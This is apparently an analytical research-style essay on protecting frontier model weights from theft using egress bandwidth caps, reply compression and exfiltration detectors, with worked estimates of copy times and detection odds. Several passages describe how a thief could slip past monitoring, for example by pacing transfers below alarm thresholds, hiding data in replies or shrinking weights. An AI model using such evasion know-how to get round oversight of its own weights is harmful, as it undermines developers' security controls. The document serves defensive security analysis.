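Copying takes longer in every row if the cap stays fixed. If the cap doubles each year, a thief would need less time in 2028 than the 14.4 days needed in 2026, unless the model also at least doubled in size each year.

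Raising the cap also makes any smaller models behind it faster to copy. Suppose a developer raises its cap from 10 to 34 Mb/s because its new flagship has 10 trillion parameters, but keeps an older model of Kimi K3's size in the same data centre. The flagship would take 14 days to copy, but the older model's copy time would fall from 14 days to about four. At the new cap, a model with 0.5 trillion parameters, stored at 4.25 bits per parameter, would take 17 hours.

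RAND suggests limiting output to a percentage of the size of the weights, so the limit rises as models grow. At 5% a year, the limit would be 67 kilobits per second for a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4.25 bits per parameter, compared with 20 for Kimi K3, and copying either one would take twenty years.

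## How low a cap can be set while the model still does its work

A developer cannot set a cap below the rate at which the model must send out data to do its job. A cap of 1.6 Mb/s would make copying Kimi K3 take 90 days, but it would also limit the model's output to 17 GB a day. At about 4 bytes of English text per token, that is about 4 billion tokens a day, which may be plenty for a research group but would be far too little for a large chatbot.

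How tight a cap can be therefore depends on how much a service sends out compared with the size of its model:

**output-to-size ratio = bytes the service must send out in a period ÷ transfer size**

If the ratio is 2 per day, the service sends out twice the model's size in bytes each day. If the cap is set exactly at that level, a thief who could use all of it would have a copy in half a day. If the ratio is below 1 over the model's working life, nobody could get a full copy out through the capped link before the developer retired the model.

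In practice the cap has to be higher than average output because, as a commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* pointed out, a service needs room for spikes in traffic. If output in the busiest hour is twice the average and the cap allows for it, a thief could copy the weights in half the time it would take under a cap set at the average.

At 4 bytes per token, 390 billion output tokens take up as much space as Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights. Some estimates use 2 bytes per token, which is about right if the data centre sends each token as a number and a computer outside turns it back into text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each number takes up 17 bits, or just over 2 bytes.

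### Greenblatt's case for a very tight cap

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued that a company's best model might send out less data over its whole life than its own weights contain. His argument has five steps:

1. The best model will probably process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as it saw in training, and perhaps far fewer. With more demand than that, the company would do better to spend more on training a better model.
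2. Under the Chinchilla rule, a well-known guideline for dividing a training budget, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens processed in use should therefore be within a few factors of ten of the number of parameters.
3. Most of those tokens are probably prompts, which come from outside and do not have to go back out.
4. A model's replies compress well if the receiving computer has a weaker model that can guess most of the text.
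5. The compressed replies may therefore add up to less than the weights.

The first two steps allow a wide range of values, and the conclusion holds for only some of them. Kimi K3 stores about 4.5 bits per parameter, and Greenblatt's optimistic figure for compressed text is 0.1 bits per token, so the model's compressed output would be as large as its weights after 45 tokens per parameter. After 20 tokens per parameter, the output would be less than half the size of the weights, and after 200 it would be more than four times their size.

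Greenblatt estimated the output of a hypothetical GPT-6. He assumed that GPT-4's weights compress to 1 TB and that each new generation has ten times as many parameters, which puts GPT-6 at 100 TB. He then imagined it writing a 100,000-token book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, that is 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 10 TB. An attacker who used all 10 TB to send stolen weights instead would get a tenth of the model.

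Without compression, the same books would fill 3,200 TB, or 32 times the size of the model. The example depends on text shrinking 320-fold and on the model being very large. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each is 5.3 TB, so even the compressed books would be nearly twice its size.

Greenblatt named the ratio of generated tokens to parameters as the main source of uncertainty. Partly for that reason, he gave only a 25% chance that a cap would provide a cheap, strong guarantee, and a 60% chance that it would add a useful layer of defence.

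In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, he called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because developers, OpenAI in particular, had moved to smaller models. A smaller model that writes the same amount of text has a higher output-to-size ratio. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had around 100 billion parameters. But he thought the shift to smaller models mattered less than it seemed, because o1-mini and similar models write long chains of reasoning that users do not usually need to receive.

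### How far replies can shrink

Greenblatt's compression scheme uses two data centres and a second, weaker model that the developer can afford to lose:

1. The outer data centre receives a customer's prompt and passes it to the inner one with an ID and, if the reply involves random choices, a seed for them.
2. The protected model, which exists only in the inner data centre, writes the reply.
3. The inner data centre compresses the reply with the help of the weaker model and sends it out with the ID.
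4. The outer data centre has its own copy of the weaker model. It uses this to reconstruct the reply exactly, then sends it to the customer.

The weaker model saves space by predicting each token from the text before it. The usual method, arithmetic coding, uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model gave a higher probability. A token given a 90% chance takes about 0.15 bits, and one given a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 10. The University of Washington's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a simpler method, which stores the correct token's position in the model's ranked list of predictions. Most of these positions are small numbers, which take up little space.

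Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for Greenblatt's post with Pythia, a family of open research models. He trained a larger Pythia model to follow instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers from the larger one. The answers compressed to less than 1 bit per token, and they compressed further as both models grew. The test was fairly easy, since the larger model always chose its most likely token. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that this approach alone would get below 0.1 bits per token. To lower the figure further, he suggested training the large model to write text that the small one can predict easily.

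*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports measurements on more realistic text, including large collections of chatbot conversations. The bits per token below are based on an assumed 4 bytes, or 32 bits, of original text per token.

| Method | Compressed size ÷ original size | Bits per original token | Reply arrives word for word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | 0.33 | 11 | Yes |
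| A 7-billion-parameter model, on chatbot conversations | 0.18 | 5.8 | Yes |
| The same model with adapters for different topics | 0.09 | 2.9 | Yes |
| A shorter rewrite, then compression (maths and programming answers) | 0.03 | 1 | No |
| Greenblatt's optimistic figure | 0.003 | 0.1 | Yes |

The best word-for-word result, 2.9 bits per token, is still 29 times what Greenblatt hoped for. At that rate, the output takes up as much space as the weights after only about 1.6 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the 20 in his argument. But the text in these tests came from many different models that nobody had trained to write predictably, so a developer who controlled both models might do better.

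The paper's title refers to a far more extreme method, in which Haiku, a small Claude model, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus, a large Claude model, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones. Only ten bits leave, compared with about 18,000 for a typical full answer to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition.

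But most of the improvement does not seem to come from those ten bits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku with Opus's answers fixed 23% of the problems it had got wrong and Opus had got right. It still fixed 19% when it answered its own questions. On the AIME problems, it fixed 7% with Opus's answers and 11% with its own, though there were only 34 problems. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that the method would stretch a one-day theft to 250 days if it worked every time, but says it is not ready for production.

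Compression also takes computing power. The database researchers Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that compression with language models is painfully slow and that recent papers leave out running times. Greenblatt's scheme would run the weaker model over every reply twice, once on each side of the boundary. On the receiving side, the model has to work one token at a time, since it needs each token before it can predict the next. A developer might accept this extra computation on every reply to protect a model worth billions.

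### What large services send out now

Companies usually publish the number of tokens their models process, which includes prompts. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives a total of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, or about 105 trillion a day. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that by October, outside developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's programming interfaces (APIs), or about 46 trillion a day, up 40% in three months. Asplund (2026) reports in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* that the routing service OpenRouter handled over 3 trillion a day in June.

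The best public evidence on how much of this is output comes from OpenRouter's records. *State of AI* (2026) analyses billions of requests, using separate token counts for prompts and replies but not the text. Buteau, in *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, gives the study's averages as more than 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 reply tokens per request. Output is therefore about 6% of the total, down from 9% when the averages were around 1,500 and 150. Both figures support Greenblatt's claim that most tokens are prompts.

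The next table applies the 6% share (more exactly, 400 out of 6,400) to each service. It also includes a group of very heavy users, a three-person team at OpenAI whose roughly 100 coding agents used 603 billion tokens in 30 days (Tom's Hardware, *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, 2026).

| Service | Tokens processed per day | Estimated output per day | Copies of Kimi K3 per day | Average rate needed |
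|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products (May 2026) | 105 trillion | 26 TB | 17 | 2.4 Gb/s |
| Google, APIs only (October 2026) | 46 trillion | 11.5 TB | 7 | 1.1 Gb/s |
| OpenRouter (June 2026) | 3 trillion | 0.75 TB | 0.5 | 69 Mb/s |
| Three people with 100 agents | 20 billion | 5 GB | 0.003 | 0.5 Mb/s |

These ratios are rough. Google's users may get longer or shorter replies than OpenRouter's, and an output share of 10% would raise every estimate by 60%. If the reply counts include hidden reasoning, the amount that has to leave the data centre is smaller. Each of the first three rows covers many models, so any single model sends out less than the total. Kimi K3 stands in for closed models of unknown size, and for a 5.3 TB model the ratios would be 3.4 times lower.

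Even so, by this estimate, Google's models write far more than the model in Greenblatt's example. They write enough text to give everyone on Earth a short book about every four months. Greenblatt chose that amount as an obviously massive total for a model's whole life.

Compression would help a lot. The next table shows how quickly a thief who used the whole cap could copy 1.56 TB if the cap were no higher than average output.

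| Service | No compression | Word for word (0.09) | Shorter rewrite (0.03) | Greenblatt's 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 1.4 hours | 16 hours | 2 days | 19 days |
| Google, APIs only | 3.3 hours | 36 hours | 4.5 days | 43 days |
| OpenRouter | 2 days | 23 days | 69 days | 1.8 years |
| Three people with 100 agents | 10 months | 9 years | 28 years | 270 years |

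With compression that researchers have already demonstrated, a service the size of OpenRouter could delay a theft by about three weeks. A service as large as Google's would need compression close to Greenblatt's optimistic figure to get the same delay.

The trend also favours the thief. Google's monthly total grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while the files of Moonshot AI's largest model grew only 1.5-fold between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. If traffic and model size both kept growing at those rates, the output-to-size ratio would rise more than fourfold a year, and one year's growth would cut the elevenfold gain from word-for-word compression to about 2.5-fold.

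### The 800-gigabyte objection

*Defending against model weight exfiltration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that restricting a model's replies "isn't feasible" because the servers exist to send out large volumes of data. It cites a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT generated 100 billion words a day. The post estimates this at about 200 GB and assumes a daily limit of 800 GB, which leaves room for growth. At that limit, a thief could copy 1,000 GB of weights in 1.25 days.

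The 200 GB figure is too low because it allows only 2 bytes per word, and correcting it makes the objection stronger. Greenblatt's imaginary books have 100,000 tokens for every 70,000 words, so 100 billion words are about 143 billion tokens. At 4 bytes each, they take up about 570 GB. A limit of 800 GB would have left room for only 40% growth since early 2024, and Google's estimated output today is over 30 times that limit.

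One reply is that a large service divides its traffic among many data centres, each of which can have its own, lower limit. With the 800 GB split evenly among ten sites, an intruder at one of them would need 12.5 days to copy the same weights. The split slows an intruder who has broken into a single site, but not one who controls all ten.

A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated the traffic per site. Google was processing about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. The commenter assumed that 10% of these were output, at 2 bytes each, and that Google had ten data centres, which gave 700 GB per site per day. After extrapolating a further 16-fold growth over eight months, the commenter settled on 1 to 10 TB per site per day, the same range they gave for the size of the models.

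The extrapolation was much too steep, since Google's total in May 2026 was only about three times that of July 2025. But the range still looks reasonable. Dividing the 26 TB from the table among ten sites gives 2.6 TB each, enough to copy out Kimi K3's weights in 14 hours. Word-for-word compression would lengthen that to 6.6 days. To reach 90 days at each site, Google would have to spread the compressed traffic over about 140 sites with separate caps. If every site held the model, Google would have about 140 copies of the weights to guard.

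### Mass-market text

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products have 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each user received an average of 325 tokens a day, or about 230 words, the replies would contain as much data each day as a full copy of Kimi K3's weights. At 1,000 tokens each, they would equal about 3 copies a day, and the replies would have to be compressed 280-fold to fit under a cap low enough to make a theft take 90 days.

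A company can lower the ratio for its best model by using weaker ones for most of the traffic. This is why Greenblatt's argument applies only to the best model. He expected the scheme to work less well, or cost more, for weaker models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, would take up about 150 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter, so it would need to generate only 38 billion tokens for its output to match the size of its weights. A cap may not be able to protect a small model that is valuable in its own right if many customers use it.

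Greenblatt also considered an intruder who trains a smaller imitation of the protected model inside the data centre and takes that out instead. This would get around a cap based on the size of the original. He thought the training would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

### Images, audio and video

Images and audio take up far more space than text. A 1 MB image is as large as 250,000 tokens of text, or two and a half of Greenblatt's books. A service that sent out 1.56 million such images a day would have an output-to-size ratio of 1 for Kimi K3. OpenAI would send that many if one in 770 of its weekly users received one image each day. About 700 hours of video a day at 5 Mb/s would also bring the ratio to 1.

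Karvonen suggests placing weak models on both sides of the boundary to compress and reconstruct images and audio, much as Greenblatt's scheme does for text. The models might also help filter out hidden data. Image and sound files are usually compressed already, though, so it is unclear how much further they could shrink without a visible or audible change.

A developer could also generate bulky files such as images outside the protected area. The protected language model would send out a short description, and a separate, less sensitive image model would draw the picture. This works only if the protected model doesn't produce the image itself. If a single model handles text, pictures and sound, its cap has to be high enough for all three.

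### A model used only inside the company

A cap can be much tighter when customers have no access to the model. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard mainly for this case. They envision a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best models would be worth more for that work than for sale to customers. In their design, the capped Weight Enclaves sit inside a wider protected network with no internet connection.

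Reading speed limits how much output people can use. RAND's suggested limit of 5% of the weights per year would let Kimi K3 send about 214 MB a day, which is 53 million tokens or 37 million words. At 250 words a minute, that is enough to keep about 300 people reading for eight hours a day, or over 3,000 with lossless compression. A company whose staff used the model only by chatting with it could probably work under this limit, at which stealing all the weights would take twenty years.

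Agents are much harder to accommodate, because they can use text far faster than people can read it. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. The three-person team from the tables used six times as much. If 6% of those tokens were output, the team generated about 150 GB that month. This estimate may be too high for coding agents, since programming requests often include more than 20,000 prompt tokens. Multiplying the team's 7.6 million requests by the average reply of 400 tokens gives only 12 GB.

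At the higher estimate, a hundred such teams sharing one model could send out 500 GB a day. If the cap were set at that level, a thief who used all of it could copy Kimi K3 in three days. So keeping a model away from customers does not by itself make the ratio low.

A company can choose where its agents work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving into the enclave any systems that exchange large amounts of data with the model, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. The enclave can also strip out the model's reasoning, combine results before sending them, or send a short experiment plan for less capable models outside to carry out. The middle data centre in Greenblatt's nested design serves the same purpose for researchers who use the model heavily. He also suggests discarding all but the best of a model's candidate answers before anything leaves.

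If the hundred teams kept 99% of their agents' output inside, only 5 GB a day would have to leave, an average of about 0.5 Mb/s. A thief who used the entire cap would need ten months to copy the model, or about nine years if the developer also compressed the text.

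## Detection windows: transfer time against the time needed to notice and respond

An egress cap slows a theft down, but somebody still has to stop it. The cap helps only if the defenders can cut the connection before the thief has a working copy:

**containment time < transfer time**

The detection window runs from the first stolen byte to the last, so it equals the transfer time if the thief sends data continuously. If an alarm goes off 20 hours after the first byte, analysts take 10 hours to rule out an innocent explanation, and managers take 2 more to agree to disconnect the service, the containment time is 32 hours. A thief who fills a 100 Mb/s cap needs about 35 hours to copy 1.56 TB, so the team would stop the transfer less than three hours before it finished, and the thief would keep 92% of the model. A copy that nearly complete might still work well. Under a 10 Mb/s cap, the thief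 would get only 9% in the same 32 hours.

Anthropic's stated goal for its egress controls amounts to the same condition.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

AI developers don't seem to have published their containment times, so the nearest benchmark comes from ordinary break-ins. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder is in a network before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs. Intrusions involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

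| Benchmark from Mandiant | Dwell time | Cap at which copying 1.56 TB takes as long |
|---|---|---|
| All investigations (median) | 14 days | 10 Mb/s |
| Espionage (median) | 122 days | 1.2 Mb/s |
| BRICKSTORM (average) | 393 days | 0.4 Mb/s |

Dwell time runs from break-in to detection, but the window for copying weights runs from the first byte sent until someone cuts the connection, so none of these figures measures that window directly. An intruder may need days or weeks after the break-in to reach the weights, which makes the window shorter than the dwell time, while any delay between detection and cutting the connection makes it longer. Mandiant's figures don't show which difference is larger.

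A closely watched cluster should detect intruders sooner than the median. Mandiant links the longest stays to equipment that lacks the usual monitoring software, and a developer can monitor a few buildings full of AI chips far more closely than most companies monitor their office networks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* points out that servers running a model only take in prompts and send out replies in a fixed format, so unusual traffic should stand out. But demand for a model varies greatly from hour to hour, which could hide some of a thief's activity.

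Detection could also take longer than 14 days, because frontier weights would attract the most capable spies, whose victims took 122 days to notice them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage groups deliberately target network devices such as routers, which typically lack monitoring. A router may also be what enforces the egress cap. Only 52% of victims first found the evidence themselves. Outsiders told another 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom. Someone stealing weights has no reason to announce it, and outsiders might see nothing until the stolen model was in use.

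A developer can replace these benchmarks with its own measurement. Mandiant recommends hiring testers to imitate an attack and timing how long the security team takes to detect and respond to it. For a slow theft, the testers also have to check whether the evidence lasts long enough. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which Mandiant considers too short. At 1 Mb/s, copying 1.56 TB takes 144 days, so the logs of the first 54 days would be gone by the time the copy finished.

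### Hours, weeks or years

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* divides thefts into three regimes according to what could stop them.

| Regime | Example for 1.56 TB | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: over before people can intervene | 21 minutes at 10 Gb/s | An automatic cutoff |
| Intermediate: days or weeks | 14 days at 10 Mb/s | An incident-response team |
| Slow: months or years | 144 days at 1 Mb/s | The same team, or the model becoming obsolete |

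The paper gives no exact boundary between fast and intermediate thefts. A theft at 100 Mb/s, which takes 35 hours, would be intermediate for a team that works around the clock but fast for one that doesn't work weekends.

A thief facing a working detector must either copy the weights quickly and get caught or copy them slowly enough to stay below the detector's threshold. With the paper's check on outgoing replies, stealing a 1 TB model undetected from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

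The 200 days apply only to a thief who wants to avoid the alarm. A thief who ignores the alarm can still finish in a day if nobody responds, so containment has to take less than a day.

The response can itself slow the transfer and give defenders more time. One of the paper's suggestions is to temporarily reduce how much a suspect account or system may send, before anyone has confirmed a theft. Suppose an alarm goes off 10 hours into a 35-hour theft at 100 Mb/s and automatically lowers the cap to 10 Mb/s. The rest of the copying would then take about 10 days instead of 25 hours. In that time, defenders can isolate the machines involved, compare their software with a clean version and contact the users whose traffic looked odd.

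Automatic cuts are tolerable only if false alarms are rare, because each one slows the service for paying customers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* found that a simple alarm based on the 2025 check missed one kind of simulated attack and flagged nearly all honest traffic. It also found that a test that pooled evidence from many replies caught that attack on all four models and raised no false alarms.

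### The chance that a theft finishes

Nobody can know in advance on which day an alarm will go off, so it helps to treat detection as a matter of chance. If *p* is the chance of detecting the thief on any given day, and the transfer takes *T* days, then:

**chance that the theft finishes undetected = (1 − *p*)^*T***

The thief has to escape detection on every day of the transfer, so the daily chances of escaping multiply. Copying 1.56 TB at 100 Mb/s takes 1.44 days. If the chance of detection is 5% per day, the thief has a 93% chance (0.95^1.44) of finishing undetected. At 10 Mb/s the transfer takes 14.4 days, and the chance falls to 48%. At 1 Mb/s it takes 144 days, and the chance is below 0.1%.

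If defenders have a 5% chance of detecting an intruder each day, they catch half of all intruders within 13.5 days, which is close to Mandiant's overall median. The table adds three other values.

| Daily chance of detection | Half of thieves caught within | Finishes at 100 Mb/s | Finishes at 10 Mb/s | Finishes at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never |
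| 5% | 13.5 days | 93% | 48% | 0.06% |
| 0.57% (matches the espionage median) | 122 days | 99% | 92% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 693 days | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

A tight bandwidth cap can't make up for very poor detection. If the chance of catching the thief is 0.1% a day, even a theft that took almost five months would usually succeed. Good detection can't make up for a loose cap either, since a team with a 50% chance of catching the thief each day would still fail to stop the theft more than a third of the time at 100 Mb/s.

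Defenders can also use the formula to set a bandwidth cap. If the daily chance of detection is 5%, the transfer must take 90 days to give a thief at most a 1% chance of finishing. For 1.56 TB, that means a cap of 1.6 Mb/s. A defender who accepts a 10% chance needs only 45 days and can allow 3.2 Mb/s.

The calculation so far assumes that detection ends the theft at once. If the team needs *c* days to confirm and cut off a transfer, an alarm in the last *c* days comes too late, and the exponent becomes *T* − *c*. If *c* is three days and the daily chance of detection is 5%, the thief's chance of finishing at 10 Mb/s rises from 48% to 56%. At 100 Mb/s the thief always finishes, because the whole transfer takes less time than the response. At 1 Mb/s, the three-day delay makes almost no difference.

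The formula also assumes that the chance of detection is the same every day. A thief may be more likely to be caught on the first day on an unfamiliar network than on the fiftieth, when the traffic has come to look normal. If so, most detections would happen early, and lengthening the transfer would help less than the table suggests.

### A published model of a quiet theft

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, which uses the same survival formula, applies it to a service that resembles GPT-4. The model estimates the transfer time from the amount of data that users receive:

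**days = size of the weights × shrinkage ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × usable share of each reply)**

The inputs are order-of-magnitude guesses:

- The weights have 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB.
- The service has 100 million daily users, and the thief controls up to 200,000 of the accounts, or 0.2%.
- Stolen data can make up at most a tenth of what those accounts receive.
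- The average user receives 10 pages of text a day, which is about 30 KB.
- The weights either keep their full size or shrink 32-fold.
- The chance of detection is 0.1% a day.

With text alone, the thief gets 600 MB a day, so the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The paper also covers users who receive an image, half an hour of speech or half an hour of video a day. The table shows the formulas' results for each kind of service.

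| What the average user receives each day | Time at full size | Chance of finishing | Time if shrunk 32-fold | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

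A single daily image shortens the theft by a factor of 51, more than the 32-fold shrinkage does. This assumes that images leave through the servers that hold the language model's weights. If separate machines produced the images, the estimate would go back to the one in the first row.

In the text-only case, the service sends out 3 TB a day. The thief uses a tenth of each reply on 0.2% of the accounts, or 0.02% of the day's output. A thief who abandoned caution and used the entire 3 TB would need 1.2 days to copy out the full-size weights.

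Some of the inputs seem favorable to the thief. Ten pages a day for 100 million people comes to 500 billion words daily, five times what Sam Altman said ChatGPT was generating in early 2024. At Altman's figure, the text-only theft would take 30,000 days. But recent models may take up much less space than 3.6 TB. Copying 1.56 TB would take 2,600 days with the other inputs unchanged, including the 500 billion words a day.

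The 32-fold shrinkage is more doubtful. It leaves half a bit per parameter, and the paper's accuracy tests on small models did not go that low. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 48.4 on the knowledge test MMLU at 0.58 bits per parameter, down from 56.5. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper also measured how far shrinking distorts the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. The results suggest that large models may tolerate more shrinkage, but the researchers did not run full tests of that model's abilities. The 188-day figure is therefore best treated as a pessimistic case. Shrinking would also save less transfer time if the developer already stores its weights compactly, since going from Kimi K3's 4.5 bits to half a bit is only a ninefold reduction.

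The weakest assumption for judging a cap is the fixed 0.1% daily chance of detection. The thief takes 600 MB a day in the text-only case and 23 TB, about 38,500 times as much, in the video case, yet the daily risk is the same in both. The paper lists this among its limitations and assumes that attackers would adjust their activity to keep the risk low. But an attacker who slowed down to do so would no longer finish in 3.7 hours, so the last rows of the table understate either the transfer time or the risk of detection.

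### When faster transfers are easier to notice

We could instead assume that each stolen gigabyte has the same small chance, *q*, of setting off an alarm. The chance that a theft of *G* gigabytes finishes is then (1 − *q*)^*G*. This doesn't depend on the transfer time, because a thief who sends data ten times as slowly runs about a tenth of the risk each day for ten times as many days.

Setting *q* to about 0.05% per gigabyte allows a comparison with the fixed daily chance. Both then give a 5% risk per day at 10 Mb/s, which transfers 108 GB a day.

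| Rate of theft | Transfer time for 1.56 TB | Chance of finishing, fixed 5% per day | Daily risk if it depends on volume | Chance of finishing if risk depends on volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mb/s | 1.4 days | 93% | 40% | 48% |
| 10 Mb/s | 14.4 days | 48% | 5% | 48% |
| 1 Mb/s | 144 days | 0.06% | 0.5% | 48% |

If the chance of detection is the same each day, lowering the cap from 10 to 1 Mb/s nearly eliminates the threat, but it has no effect if detection depends on the volume of data sent. Shrinking the weights helps the thief in both cases, because it reduces both the data to send and the days needed to send it.

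Random checks on outgoing replies behave much like the volume model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes rerunning a random sample of replies and calculates how large the sample must be. If 1% of replies carry stolen data, checking about 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does. If the thief uses only 0.01% of replies, the number rises to about 46,000, but copying the weights also takes longer, and the checks continue throughout.

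A thief who could fit 2 KB of stolen data into each reply would need 500 million replies to send 1 TB. A server that checked one reply in a million by rerunning it would check 500 of these on average, whether the theft took a week or a year. A thief who put less data in each reply would need more replies, so the server would check more of them, although each would contain weaker evidence.

The chance of detection can also rise faster than the rate of leakage. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* reports that on one model, a 2.5-fold increase in the rate raised the share of simulated thefts caught from about 6% to 100%. On another model, the test caught none at any of three rates for the same type of attack. Where detection is this sensitive to speed, as on the first model, a thief gains by slowing down even if the cap would allow a faster transfer.

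As an extreme case, suppose an alarm always goes off when more than 20 GB of unexplained data leaves in a day and never goes off below that. A careful thief would send just under 20 GB a day and take 78 days to copy 1.56 TB, whether the cap was 10 Mb/s or 100 Mb/s. The alarm's threshold would limit the transfer rate, so halving it would double the transfer time. Lowering the cap would have no effect until it fell below about 1.9 Mb/s, the rate that corresponds to 20 GB a day.

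### A lower cap or a better alarm

Data continues to leave between the alarm and the cutoff, and the cap determines how much. The volume model leaves out this delay, which is why it seems to imply that caps are pointless. The next table assumes that the response takes one day and that the risk depends on volume, as before. The last column doubles the alarm's sensitivity.

| Cap | Data that can leave during the response | Chance that 1.56 TB gets out | With an alarm twice as sensitive |
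|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 10.8 TB | 100% | 100% |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.08 TB | 80% | 63% |
| 10 Mb/s | 108 GB | 50% | 25% |
| 1 Mb/s | 11 GB | 48% | 23% |

At 1 Gb/s the alarm is useless, because a thief can copy out the whole model before anyone can react. Lowering the cap to 100 Mb/s and then to 10 Mb/s greatly reduces the thief's chance of success. Lowering it further to 1 Mb/s reduces that chance by only two percentage points, while doubling the alarm's sensitivity at 10 Mb/s cuts the chance in half.

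A developer with volume alarms should first lower the cap until the transfer takes many times as long as the response, and then focus on the alarms. If the response takes one day, a two-week transfer time provides nearly all of the benefit. If it takes one week, the same benefit would require a transfer time of about 14 weeks, or a cap of 1.5 Mb/s, so speeding up the response would also make a looser cap acceptable.

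This advice changes if defenders can also catch an intruder in ways that don't depend on data volume. Staff may notice a strange login, an informant may come forward, or a routine software update may uncover the intruder's tools. The chance of such a discovery grows with time, however little data leaves. Suppose these methods alone would expose half of all intruders within 122 days. Combined with the original volume alarm and a one-day response, they reduce the intruder's chance of success to 46% at 10 Mb/s and 21% at 1 Mb/s. The tighter cap is then worth having again, because it gives defenders more time to discover the intruder in these other ways.

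Both sources of detection probably contribute in any real system, but in unknown proportions. A very busy service may be unable to lower its cap, because its replies already need 100 Mb/s or more, so its remaining options are better alarms and a faster response. A research group that can work within a 1 Mb/s cap gets some protection from the longer transfer time alone, even if its alarms are worse than it thinks.

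Alarms based on traffic volume need to track totals over months. At 1 Mb/s, a thief sends about 11 GB a day, which may look unremarkable, but the total over five months equals the size of the model and is much harder to explain. A system that compares each day only with the day before would miss the theft, and so would one that deletes its records after 90 days. A running total takes only a few bytes per connection, so a developer could keep it for years even if full logs were too expensive to store.

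### When a slow theft stops being worthwhile

A transfer can also take so long that the thief gains little even if nobody ever notices it. Stolen weights are useful only while they give their holder something that isn't openly available. If open models catch up before the transfer finishes, the thief could have downloaded one of those instead.

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of the deadline. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index, which combines results from many tests, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score rises by 14 points a year, so an 8-point gain would normally take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps, but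 the difference shows how imprecise the estimate is.

Other estimates are mostly longer. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests may be the better guide, since developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have not seen. For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10.

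| Useful life | Cap at which copying 1.56 TB takes as long | The same if the weights shrink 4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 Mb/s | 0.3 Mb/s |
| 7 months | 0.7 Mb/s | 0.17 Mb/s |
| 10 months | 0.5 Mb/s | 0.12 Mb/s |

If copying began the day the closed model came out, a thief limited to one of the caps in this table would end up with nothing better than an open model. At 10 Mb/s, however, the thief would finish in two weeks and have three and a half months left of a four-month useful life. Faster progress in open models makes the defender's task easier by allowing looser caps, but it also reduces the value of the weights being protected.

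The developer's own releases also shorten the useful life of a stolen copy. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 over the next eight and a half months. The gaps between releases ranged from 28 to 98 days and averaged 65. During a 144-day theft, OpenAI would typically release two newer models. The thief would have to finish copying an outdated model or start again, unless the new weights were similar enough to the old ones that the thief could send only the changes.

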